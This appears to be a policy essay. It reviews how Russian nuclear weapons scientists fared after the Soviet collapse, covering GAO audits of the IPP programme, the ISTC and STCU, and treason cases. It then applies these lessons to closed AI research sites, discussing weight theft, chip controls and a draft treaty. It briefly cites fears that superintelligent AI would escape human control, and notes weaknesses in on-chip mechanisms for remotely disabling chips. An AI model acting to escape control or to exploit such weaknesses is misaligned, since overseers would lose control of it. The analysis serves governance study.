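The recovery began with the crash of 1998, which weakened the rouble and helped Russian factories by making imports expensive. The price of oil also rose, from about $12 a barrel that year to around $70 in 2007. According to GAO, the economy grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1998 and 2006. Foreign debt fell from about 96 per cent of national output in 1999 to about 5 per cent in April 2007, when the government held more than $113 billion in a reserve fund. The treasury, which had paid out only half of Minatom's budget in 1996, could now afford to pay it in full.

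The government also wanted more from the weapons institutes. Vladimir Putin visited Snezhinsk on 31 March 2000, five days after winning the presidency, and defence orders grew in the years that followed. Russia's conventional forces were weak, so it relied more heavily on its nuclear ones. Meanwhile, Minatom was earning money abroad, and by 2002 it was building power reactors in Iran, China and India.

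Its best foreign customer, though, was the United States. In February 1993, Russia agreed to sell 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads, enough for roughly 20,000 bombs. Plants in the closed cities turned the metal into a gas and diluted it until it could be used only in power stations. An American company, USEC, bought the diluted uranium and resold it as reactor fuel. The first shipment left in 1995 and the last in November 2013.

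Russia earned about $17 billion from the uranium deal, an average of just under $900 million a year, though the annual income was nearer $500 million around 2000. The average year's income exceeded the $836 million that the ISTC had allocated to all its projects by 2010. At the $100 a month that a typical scientist earned before the 1998 crash, paying the entire nuclear workforce of about 130,000 people would have cost some $156 million a year, or about a third of the uranium income around 2000.

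Russia was already shipping uranium to the United States in the years when staff at VNIITF in Snezhinsk went unpaid. Ozersk, Seversk, Zelenogorsk and Novouralsk got the work of diluting it, while Sarov and Snezhinsk were still waiting for money from the Finance Ministry. The sale probably kept much of the nuclear complex running, but the weapons designers were not paid regularly until federal budget funding became regular.

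### Whom IPP was paying

The Energy Department reported that by April 2007 IPP had supplemented the pay of over 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and found or reconstructed full payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people. To be paid, each person had to declare whether they had experience with weapons of mass destruction. More than half (3,472) claimed none, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out.

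IPP's rules required at least 60 per cent of a project's staff to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement. Officials at several of the American laboratories thought the minimum was 50 or 55 per cent, and one did not know there was a minimum.

The records also included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Together they earned about $3.6 million. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said that American money had helped them recruit, hire and keep younger scientists. This may have slowed the ageing of the weapons institutes, but Congress had funded the work for a different purpose. These findings are much stronger evidence for the old complaint about subsidising Russian institutes than anything the ISTC's auditors had found.

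Officials at Lawrence Livermore defended the practice by arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next, an argument that would have kept new people eligible for IPP payments indefinitely. A Los Alamos representative thought the programme should seek out people born in 1980 or later.

The figure of 54 per cent is not exact. Some weapons scientists probably did not disclose their past, since three laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law forbade asking about it. When Pentagon auditors reported that 90 per cent of the staff on one project lacked weapons experience, officials at the Pacific Northwest laboratory answered that the auditors were "just plain wrong" and that the Russians had been instructed not to discuss the subject. But nothing had prevented those scientists from declaring such experience on their payment forms. Institute directors, who certified the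 declarations, had a reason to overstate the number of weapons scientists, because a project with too few could lose its funding.

The Department's checks were weak. It usually checked the backgrounds of the leading scientists and a few of their colleagues, but the work was sometimes done by people it had not reviewed. It reviewed 18 names for a Ukrainian project to develop straw-fired boilers, but the project later paid 24 people, only 5 of whom were among those names. The American official in charge of a $250,000 project on microorganisms at a Russian institute was confident that the money supported former biological weapons scientists. In July 2007 the project leader told visiting GAO staff that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on biological weapons, and the Department cancelled the project later that month.

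The jobs were no easier to confirm. The Department credited IPP with 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs, 898 of them part-time, based on reports from the companies and institutes involved. One company official had calculated a figure by dividing the firm's spending in Russia and Ukraine by an average engineer's salary. A project on thorium fuel for reactors accounted for 510 jobs, but a separate Energy Department contract had paid for more than 400 of them, and by 2007 no more than 12 people still worked on anything related to the project. IPP had cost about $309 million since 1994, or roughly $111,000 per reported job.

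### The Department's answer

The Energy Department accepted 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations. It objected that the auditors had selected projects to review by judgement and had ignored improvements already under way. The first objection is fair, because a sample chosen that way can't give a reliable percentage for the whole programme. But Department officials had admitted to the auditors that the 16,770 included people with no weapons experience.

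The Department of Energy rejected GAO's main recommendation, to reassess whether IPP was still needed, saying it had already done so. GAO replied that the Department's 2004 and 2006 reviews had covered all its work with weapons scientists, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the Department had since closed.

Early in 2008 two senior members of the House of Representatives, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, also complained that IPP was supporting two institutes in Nizhny Novgorod that supplied equipment for Bushehr, the Iranian power reactor that Washington had spent years trying to stop. The Department answered that none of its money or technology had gone to Bushehr. That does not really meet the objection, since an institute with two sources of income can shift its own money from one project to another. But Congress had barred IPP from funding institutes that dealt with countries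 such as Iran over weapons of mass destruction, and pumps or control equipment for a civilian power station do not obviously fall under that ban. The Bushehr contracts were also good evidence that the institutes could find customers without American help.

### No plan for stopping

In September 2006 the deputy head of Rosatom said that Russia no longer needed American assistance and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security. Five of the 14 American companies that GAO interviewed thought IPP had lost its purpose in Russia. One Ukrainian institute had recently spent $500,000 on a renovation that included a marble foyer and a collection of fine art.

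Energy Department officials told the auditors in September 2007 that they did not need an exit strategy yet. They pointed out, with some justice, that the recovery was uneven and that many facilities remained vulnerable. Their targets were to support 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to find private-sector jobs for 11,000 by 2019. Both targets were based on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 specialists were at risk, although the Department had acknowledged in 2006 that the number was by then about 35,000.

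The State Department, by contrast, "graduated" institutes that paid salaries regularly and could attract money from elsewhere, meaning that they no longer needed American grants through the ISTC or its Ukrainian counterpart. GAO found that the Energy Department was running 35 projects at 17 of these institutes. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which had graduated in 2003, had received six new ones.

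The Energy Department had also begun IPP work in Iraq and Libya, at the State Department's request, and was using the programme to support an American plan for spreading civilian nuclear power. A senior official said the expansion was meant to keep the programme relevant. By May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on the Libya work, $24,000 of it in Libya and the rest at the American laboratories. This spending is a strong example of Weiner's argument that the agencies put their own interests first.

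The American programme was supposed to make up for scientists' unpaid wages, but scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes complained of waiting between three months and a year for its payments, which had to pass through as many as seven offices. By 2007 some Russian institutes were paying their staff on time.

### The ISTC leaves Moscow

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed an order withdrawing Russia from the ISTC. Russian officials said that the centre had achieved its purpose, which was broadly true. They also disliked its legal position, because parliament had never ratified the founding agreement and the centre had operated for 16 years under Yeltsin's decree. The security services probably welcomed the withdrawal.

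Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's first executive director, laid much of the blame on the donors. In his view they had kept treating Russia as a recipient of aid when it was ready to be a partner, with a proper share in the costs and the choice of work. The American record partly supports him. In 2007 GAO recommended asking Russia to share the cost of IPP projects, and the Energy Department neither agreed nor disagreed. When a successful institute "graduated", its grants ended and it received some help with commercial sales, but it gained no say in how the programme was run.

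A partnership might not have lasted. In December 2014, after the invasion of Ukraine and American sanctions, Russia ended nearly all nuclear security cooperation with the United States, including work it had valued, so a reformed ISTC in Moscow might have gained only four years.

Russia let projects already under way finish, and the centre had closed its Moscow operation by 2015. Kazakhstan became its new host on 9 December that year. The Astana Times' *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan* reports that the centre moved into Nazarbayev University in the capital.

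The centre now does rather different work. *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025), a Kazakh government notice, reports more than 50 projects in Kazakhstan over ten years, involving over 1,500 scientists and experts and more than $100 million. That is about $67,000 per person, far more than a Russian physicist could have earned at $21 a day, so wages can't have been the main expense. The notice puts the total number of scientists involved since the centre's foundation at over 76,000. Two months later the centre's executive director, Angelieva (2025), in *Kazakhstan*, gave a total of 85,000, with about $1.5 billion in funding. The two figures presumably count different things, since the centre can hardly have added 9,000 scientists in two months.

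### What Washington could still learn

The United States had also spent more than $1 billion since the early 1990s to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium at Russian sites. This work began with Hecker's question about the lunchbox, and GAO reported on its outcome in February 2020.

Until 2014, American teams rated 25 sites on whether they could keep their security systems working, based on factors such as training, maintenance and testing. Between GAO's 2010 report and the last ratings, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half. When the visits stopped, one site still had several kilometres of unfinished new fence, with guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia dropped a $1 million plan to move the guards' building closer to what they were guarding. The Americans never found out whether the sites finished such jobs themselves.

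Little new information has come out since. Moscow refused GAO's request to interview Russian officials, and the CIA did not provide the information GAO requested on threats to the material. The best site-by-site evidence dated from 2014 or earlier. American officials had learned about the sites mainly through visits to check on equipment they had paid for, and when the aid ended, they no longer had a reason to be let in.

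From the 2015 budget onwards, Congress also restricted cooperation by largely prohibiting the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia. The Energy Secretary could waive the ban, but no secretary had done so by 2020, and by then Congress had limited waivers to urgent nuclear threats. American laboratory staff said the ban discouraged even informal contact with their Russian colleagues.

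GAO interviewed six outside experts, who thought the sites were probably well defended against intruders but not against their own employees. Some feared that site managers would cut security first in a downturn because it earned no money. One expert said that the security services had tightened their hold on the closed cities, which may have made theft by insiders less likely for the time being. The same expert feared that sites would come to rely on guards and neglect the measuring and record-keeping that reveal whether anything is missing, which would be a partial return to Soviet methods.

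In February 2018, the authorities detained several engineers at VNIIEF for trying to mine cryptocurrency on the institute's supercomputer, a minor example of the insider problem.

### The closed cities today

All ten cities are still closed, and Rosatom still runs their main employers. Their populations show no sign of the feared exodus. At the 2010 census Sarov had about 92,000 residents and Snezhinsk about 49,000, both more than in 1991. Production cities such as Ozersk and Novouralsk had slightly fewer residents than in 1991 and have kept shrinking since.

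The work has changed more in the production cities than at the design institutes. The last reactor making plutonium, in Zheleznogorsk, shut down in April 2010. Warhead assembly ended at Avangard, which became part of VNIIEF, and at Start in Zarechny, as Minatom had planned in the 1990s. VNIIEF is busy with weapons again. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed five of its specialists. American officials said they had been working on a nuclear-powered missile.

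Pay is regular and by most accounts good for the region. The state has also taken the shortage of young people more seriously than it did in the 1990s. In 2021 Moscow State University opened a branch in Sarov to train physicists and mathematicians as potential recruits for the neighbouring institute. But nearly all of this still depends on Rosatom and the federal budget. Thirty years of Russian and Western conversion programmes have not given Sarov a second large employer.

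### Treason cases

Russia has grown much harsher towards scientists with foreign contacts. A 2012 law widened the definition of treason to include advice or other help to a foreign state or an international organisation, if the authorities judge that it was directed against Russia's security. In 2023 the maximum sentence rose to life imprisonment.

The best-known defendants worked on high-speed flight rather than nuclear weapons. Viktor Kudryavtsev, who worked for the space corporation Roscosmos, was in his seventies when the FSB arrested him in 2018 over a research project with a Belgian institute. The European Union had funded the project and the Russian authorities had approved it. He died in 2021, before his case went to trial. Valery Golubkin and Anatoly Gubanov, who worked on a European design for a hypersonic passenger aircraft, were each sentenced to 12 years in prison in 2023. The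 FSB also arrested three hypersonics specialists from one Novosibirsk institute within a year. Two of them, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, were sentenced to 14 and 15 years in 2024.

Their colleagues in Novosibirsk wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for secrets and found none. The courts heard the cases behind closed doors, so outsiders can't judge the evidence, and some of the defendants may have passed on something they should not have. But much of what the public knows about these cases concerns joint projects, conferences and publications, activities the ISTC spent 16 years encouraging among weapons scientists.

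The treason arrests of scientists in Novosibirsk may help prevent proliferation, but they will make a physicist in Snezhinsk as wary of answering an email from Los Alamos as one from Tehran. Western governments now have far fewer ways of hearing about trouble inside the institutes than they had in 1996.

### The American withdrawal of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the STCU, the ISTC's sister centre in Kyiv. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists the STCU among the 35 bodies outside the United Nations. The ISTC is not on the list, though the president's review of further organisations "remains ongoing".

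The order gives no separate reason for leaving any of the 66 organizations. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), says only that they no longer serve American interests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained of institutions with "little to nothing to show" for American money, according to Kyiv Post's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog*.

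It is hard to say why one centre was dropped and the other kept. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* reports that the STCU had put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects over three decades. American representatives attended its September 2025 board meeting in Moldova, which approved $16.2 million for that year, including funding for a programme led by the US National Science Foundation. In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry accused the centre of distributing grants for Pentagon research into biological weapons, which the STCU and Western governments denied.

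Two unnamed Western officials told Kyiv Post that the withdrawal risked leaving sensitive materials less secure. This seems overstated, because the STCU paid scientists for civilian research and never had an oversight role. By 2025 it was also running courses, such as one in Baku on emergency medicine after chemical or nuclear accidents. The better argument for keeping the centre was that the war had displaced Ukrainian researchers and put others out of work, making its original purpose more relevant in Ukraine than it had been for twenty years. The European Union remains a donor, but Euromaidan Press describes the United States as one of only two major donors.

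The ISTC still operates. According to the ISTC, the United States was among the parties at its board meeting in November 2024. In December 2025 the board met online under Ronald Lehman, the American who had called the centre a "safety valve" in 1998. The ISTC reports that the board approved a budget for 2026 and three Japanese-funded projects. One will study how wild cereals in Kazakhstan adapt to radioactive contamination, and the other two are about making hydrogen.

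Some American involvement remained in mid-2026. The ISTC's news page had an item on a training simulator for small reactors, which American companies had built for the Institute of Nuclear Physics in Kazakhstan. Another item was about a seminar in Bishkek that June, where the European Union would explain its sanctions to local businesses.

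## What the record implies for a closed AI research site whose sponsor weakens

In 2025, fifteen years after Russia announced that it was leaving the ISTC, a draft treaty on artificial intelligence cited the centre as a precedent. The draft came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that AI much smarter than people at every mental task would escape human control and could wipe out humanity. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts work towards it, possibly for decades. They refer to the ISTC when discussing the researchers who would lose their jobs.

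An AI enclave is a closed site where a state or group of states concentrates advanced AI research and the people who do it. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large secret state facility exists yet, but think this may change as governments see what is at stake. Others have proposed a joint global project to keep countries from racing each other, and Scher and colleagues would accept a globally monitored one as part of the way out of the halt they propose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat advanced AI as a national security problem comparable to nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty compares the treaty to nuclear non-proliferation agreements. No AI enclave is known to have lost its sponsor, so any account of what would happen is inference, and the Soviet cities are probably the closest precedent.

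### What the draft treaty offers displaced researchers

Under Article IX of the draft, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with its AI researchers and punishes forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such research, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations that had done it. The article provides no money for anyone who loses a job. Only the commentary discusses such support, where Scher and colleagues write that the ISTC shows how incentives can complement penalties. They also cite the German rocket engineers whom the United States hired after 1945 as an example of controlling researchers by paying them well.

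The ISTC is cited mainly as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but it is a poor one. The centre monitored only the days it paid for, and Arms Control Wonk pointed out in 2010 that the ISTC knew how many scientists it had helped but not how many it had missed. It is a much better precedent for paying researchers. A treaty that drew on the ISTC for this purpose would include the pay in the article itself and base its monitoring on a different model.

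The AI researchers of concern would be about as few as the Soviet bomb designers were. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. They added up the contributors listed for six developers' models, got 2,708, and nearly doubled it to cover companies that publish too little to count. The critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, who headed an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The comparable estimates for Soviet weapons were about 2,000 designers and 100 to 200 people who could direct a whole programme. Like the nuclear estimates, the AI counts are weak because someone has to decide who matters, in this case among the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

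The draft assumes a much easier situation than a failing enclave would face. In it, two rich governments decide to stop the researchers' work, and they could afford to look after the researchers. The Russian government didn't have the money to do that in Sarov and, by 1995, had little ability to get its own pay orders carried out.

### Copies and chips

A Soviet warhead designer who reached Tehran would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which was heavy, scarce and hard to make. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

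Theft is also harder to notice at an AI site. A good inventory was an answer to Hecker's question about the lunchbox, because stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall. Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory won't reveal the theft, though the site can still log who opens the file and monitor its network.

Computing is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling the chips, the factories and cloud access could contain countries that refuse to join. Such control would work well against a state trying to train its own model with a defector's help, but much less well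 against one that already had a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips may be enough to run a large model, but they are far too few to train one.

The barrier also falls over time, much faster than it ever did for uranium enrichment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Over five years, the length of Russia's usual exit ban for people with secrets, that is a 243-fold drop. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and leaves those below 10^22 unmonitored. A model that took 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, so anyone could train it without telling an inspector. For this reason, Scher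 and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, which would slow the fall if the restriction held.

### Who would hire them

Soviet weapons scientists had very few foreign customers, and the ones they had were slow and suspicious. In the 1990s the weapons institutes in Moscow, where other employers were hiring, reportedly lost far more of their staff than those in Sarov and Snezhinsk. A closed AI site whose sponsor weakened would probably lose staff as the Moscow institutes did, but faster, because AI researchers have many legal, very well-paid jobs open to them.

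People who can find another job within weeks are less likely to become as desperate as Danilenko was when he wrote to the Iranian embassy. But an AI researcher who joins a company takes their knowledge to someone who can apply it the same week, whereas a bomb designer who joined a local bank took theirs out of use. Breaking up an AI team would therefore be more likely to spread its skill than to cause the kind of loss that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for bomb-making.

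How much harm staff departures would do depends on why the site was closed. Losing staff to a nearby company is a nuisance if the sponsor only wanted to keep a national lead, but it is the leak the sponsor feared if the site was closed because the research seemed too dangerous to do in the open. The sponsor could forbid people to leave, as the Soviet Union did. A state that did this while missing paydays would recreate the conditions at Snezhinsk in 1996, except that staff could now also work for a foreign client over the internet.

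Any rescue of a closed AI site would be expensive because it would have to compete with market salaries. An ISTC grant of a few thousand dollars a year mattered because Russian salaries were tiny and paid late. If an enclave's researchers could earn, for illustration, $500,000 a year elsewhere, matching that for 1,000 people would cost $500 million a year. By 2010, the ISTC had allocated $836 million in total to all its projects.

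### How much of the skill is in people's heads

Nuclear weapons work depended on tacit knowledge, and nobody has measured how much AI research does, but one investigation hints that some of the most valuable know-how can be written down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, which had the right to remove confidential material from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the aim was to keep back information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few pages could do that, they must contain valuable know-how. The evidence is thin, because a company has a strong incentive to redact too much.

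Research judgement seems harder to pass on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way. Luan's 150 people are presumably valuable for this judgement, and a proliferator might gain more from hiring one of them than from obtaining a folder of notes.

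AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, are meanwhile doing a growing share of the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without human help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the monitoring of training runs and 25 per cent of the coding needed to run finished models for users.

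If this continues, more of an enclave's skill will be stored in its weights, its code and the records of what its agents tried. Any one departure would then matter less, but theft of the weights would matter more because the stolen models would be much of the research staff as well as the product. The skill would also be harder to lose in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because a model keeps its abilities as long as someone keeps the file.

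The same change would make a collapse more abrupt. Staff at the Russian institutes kept coming to work through months without pay, but AI agents stop when the site can't pay for electricity, and the remaining staff may never have done the routine work themselves. Bukharin feared that Russia would lose the custodians of its warheads over ten or twenty years as they retired, whereas an AI enclave could lose most of its working capacity in an afternoon and would still need to guard its model weights.

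It remains unclear how much a skilled person can do without a large supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the METR investigation as showing that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest view of computing as a bottleneck, but that computing could still become one later. If it does, a former enclave researcher in a country without chips would be in much the same position as a warhead designer without plutonium.

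### The ISTC's two years, at the speed of AI

The ISTC opened about 24 months after Baker and Yeltsin announced it. The bombs its scientists knew how to build hardly changed in that time, but AI would change a great deal over a similar delay.

METR's researchers measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working hours, that the model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. At that rate, it would grow about 100-fold in 24 months (24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100). Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work for one person.

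The answer is sensitive to the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) had published two longer doubling times, one for models since 2023 and one for the whole series.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | about 48-fold |
| January 2026, whole series | 196 days | 3.7 | about 13-fold |

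*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Even a 10 per cent change would turn the hundredfold figure into one between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

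A hundredfold longer AI time horizon does not mean a hundredfold more danger, and some increases are harder to achieve than others of the same proportion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's own data on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's, and that the gap is growing.

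OpenAI's success rates support Naam more clearly on the level than on the speed. Its agents succeeded on 23 per cent of tasks of two to four hours in March, and on 35 per cent of tasks twice as long in October. So the length of task they could manage at a given success rate apparently more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would give almost a fourfold rise, which these figures neither confirm nor exclude, and the mix of tasks people gave the agents may have changed. Readers who doubt the hundredfold figure can use the bottom row of the table, which still gives a 13-fold change while the founders wait for translations and a vote in parliament.

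All this describes the field as a whole. An enclave that could not pay for power or new chips would fall behind it, and so would anyone who left. Danilenko's training in shock waves was decades old when he lectured in Iran, and it was probably still useful. An AI researcher's inside knowledge would become outdated much sooner. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If an enclave's lead were six months or less, an aid centre that took 24 months to set up would open about a year and a half after most of the departing researchers' secrets had lost their value. Stolen weights keep more of their value, because a two-year-old model, though no longer the best, can still do everything it could do when it was copied.

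The first six months would therefore matter most for people. The Soros foundation's $500 grants, which it paid within four months, are one example from the Soviet period of money that arrived in time. At the latest rate METR reports, the time horizon of AI models would slightly more than double in four months.

### Warning signs

The Russian institutes showed many warning signs before and during the wage crisis. Whether the same signs would be useful at an AI site is a matter of judgement, since in Russia they predicted hardship far better than they predicted proliferation.

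The government began issuing orders without funding them early on, starting with Yeltsin's unfulfilled 1992 order on priority pay. At an AI enclave, the equivalent would be chips that are budgeted but never delivered, or a power contract that lapses. But governments constantly underfund programmes, and cuts can be sensible, as most cuts to warhead production were. The useful measure is therefore the gap between what the sponsor has promised and what it has paid, whatever the programme's size.

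Wage arrears are the most obvious warning sign and possibly the least useful for an AI site. In Russia they lasted for years without an exodus, so treating every missed payday in Sarov as a proliferation alarm would have produced repeated false alarms. At a site whose staff have other offers, the best people would probably leave before the second missed payday, and accumulated arrears would be a late warning. Unpaid guards and system administrators might be a better sign, because they have fewer offers and control access to the site and its systems.

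About half of the fall in VNIIEF's share of young researchers came before the Soviet Union ended, so ageing staff was the earliest of the warning signs, though the data are shaky. The measure is also less reliable for an AI site, because a healthy one might hire few juniors if AI agents now do their work. The number of candidates who turn down the site's offers would be a better indicator.

In Tikhonov's survey, second jobs were twice as common in the nuclear cities as at the missile enterprises, but the missile specialists were keener to leave. Second jobs reflected poverty, and they may have made it possible for some scientists to stay. At a closed AI site, a second job could itself be the leak, since a researcher can consult for an outside company in the evening without travelling abroad. The site would do better to make staff declare outside work than to ban it, because staff who aren't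 being paid would mostly respond to a ban by hiding the work.

### What to arrange beforehand

The Soviet experience suggests five arrangements, none of them tested in a trial, that a sponsor could make while still solvent: reserve pay, direct payment, outside access, a plan for the model weights and an end date.

The argument against all of them is that whatever keeps researchers from leaving also keeps the team together, so a rescue may preserve a dangerous capability. VNIIEF is busy with weapons work again, and officials at some institutes credited American money with helping them recruit younger scientists. The ISTC's grants were too small to have saved VNIIEF, but a reserve large enough to retain a whole AI team might well save a site that everyone would be safer without.

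#### Reserve pay

While VNIIEF's designers went unpaid, Russia had money from the uranium sale and Sarov had a city fund, but no rule reserved any of that money for VNIIEF's wages. A wage reserve for a closed AI site would therefore have to be held outside the sponsor's treasury, under a written rule that releases it when a payday is missed. At the illustrative $500,000 per person per year, six months' pay for 1,000 people would cost $250 million.

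A sponsor might respond to such a fund by cutting its own budget sooner. To limit that, and to avoid prolonging a dangerous programme, the fund could pay only for guarding the site, documenting it and shutting it down. This work would suit custodians, but many researchers would find it dull and leave, which the sponsor may have to accept.

#### Direct payment to individuals

Paying grants into scientists' own bank accounts was one of the ISTC's best decisions, although a director could still shift a grant-holder's ordinary salary to colleagues.

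Before any crisis, a closed AI site would need a list of the scientists to be paid, and recruiters could use that list to decide whom to approach. Foreign funding would carry a worse risk, because a later government could treat the payments as treason even if an earlier one had approved them. Viktor Kudryavtsev was arrested even though Russia had approved his European-funded project.

#### Outside access

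The American and Russian laboratories moved quickly in 1992 partly because some of their scientists already knew one another. Contact also changed the Americans' view of the problem. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Experts*, they came to see safety and security in Russia as a more important challenge than brain drain, which was Washington's main worry. The NCI, which had no such earlier contacts, struggled even to get its visitors in.

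The draft AI treaty's inspection rule is far stricter on paper than the ISTC's. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for an inspection, while the ISTC's institutes had weeks, and inspectors could watch the site in the meantime. But the call requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own enclave, and those are the two sites where inspections would matter most.

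Access also carries a risk at an AI site that it did not carry at a plutonium store, because a visitor might remember valuable information and take it away. METR's work at Anthropic shows one way to handle this risk, since its staff saw confidential evidence and published their main conclusions without it. But Anthropic was willing to let them in, and METR could disclose that the company had made redactions, whereas a frightened government might refuse both the access and the disclosure.

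#### Custody or destruction of the weights

Russia's uranium sale is the best precedent for paying a site to get rid of something dangerous. The sponsor of an AI site could likewise agree that, if it stopped paying, the site would delete its most dangerous weights or hand them over in encrypted form, with the key divided among several parties.

But buyers could measure the uranium as it arrived, whereas nobody can prove that a deleted file had no copies. An enclave also has to decrypt its weights to use them, which gives insiders years of opportunity to copy them before any crisis starts. And if the code, data and chips survive, someone can train the model again. As a fallback, the draft treaty lists on-chip mechanisms that would let the executive council disable the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues admit that current technology probably has weaknesses that chip owners could exploit.

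Many sponsors would refuse to destroy the weights, since these might be the most valuable thing they had left. Custody by a second state is easier to imagine, but it would give that state the capability. Custody would have to be arranged while the sponsor was strong, because a government short of money will be tempted to sell the weights.

#### An end date

Without an exit plan, IPP was still expanding after Russian pay had recovered. The State Department did better by "graduating" institutes from its aid one at a time.

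A fixed end date is also risky. A four-year term would have sounded generous when the ISTC opened in March 1994, but it would have ended in March 1998, five months before the rouble crashed. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt when certain conditions hold, rather than on a set date. One condition is a record of several years of solving problems in making AI do what people intend. That could take decades, and a rescue fund on those terms would become a permanent employer with its own reasons to find the conditions unmet. A short term would suit AI better, perhaps a year, with the fund closing unless its funders vote to renew it. Someone other than the recipients should report on whether they still need the money.
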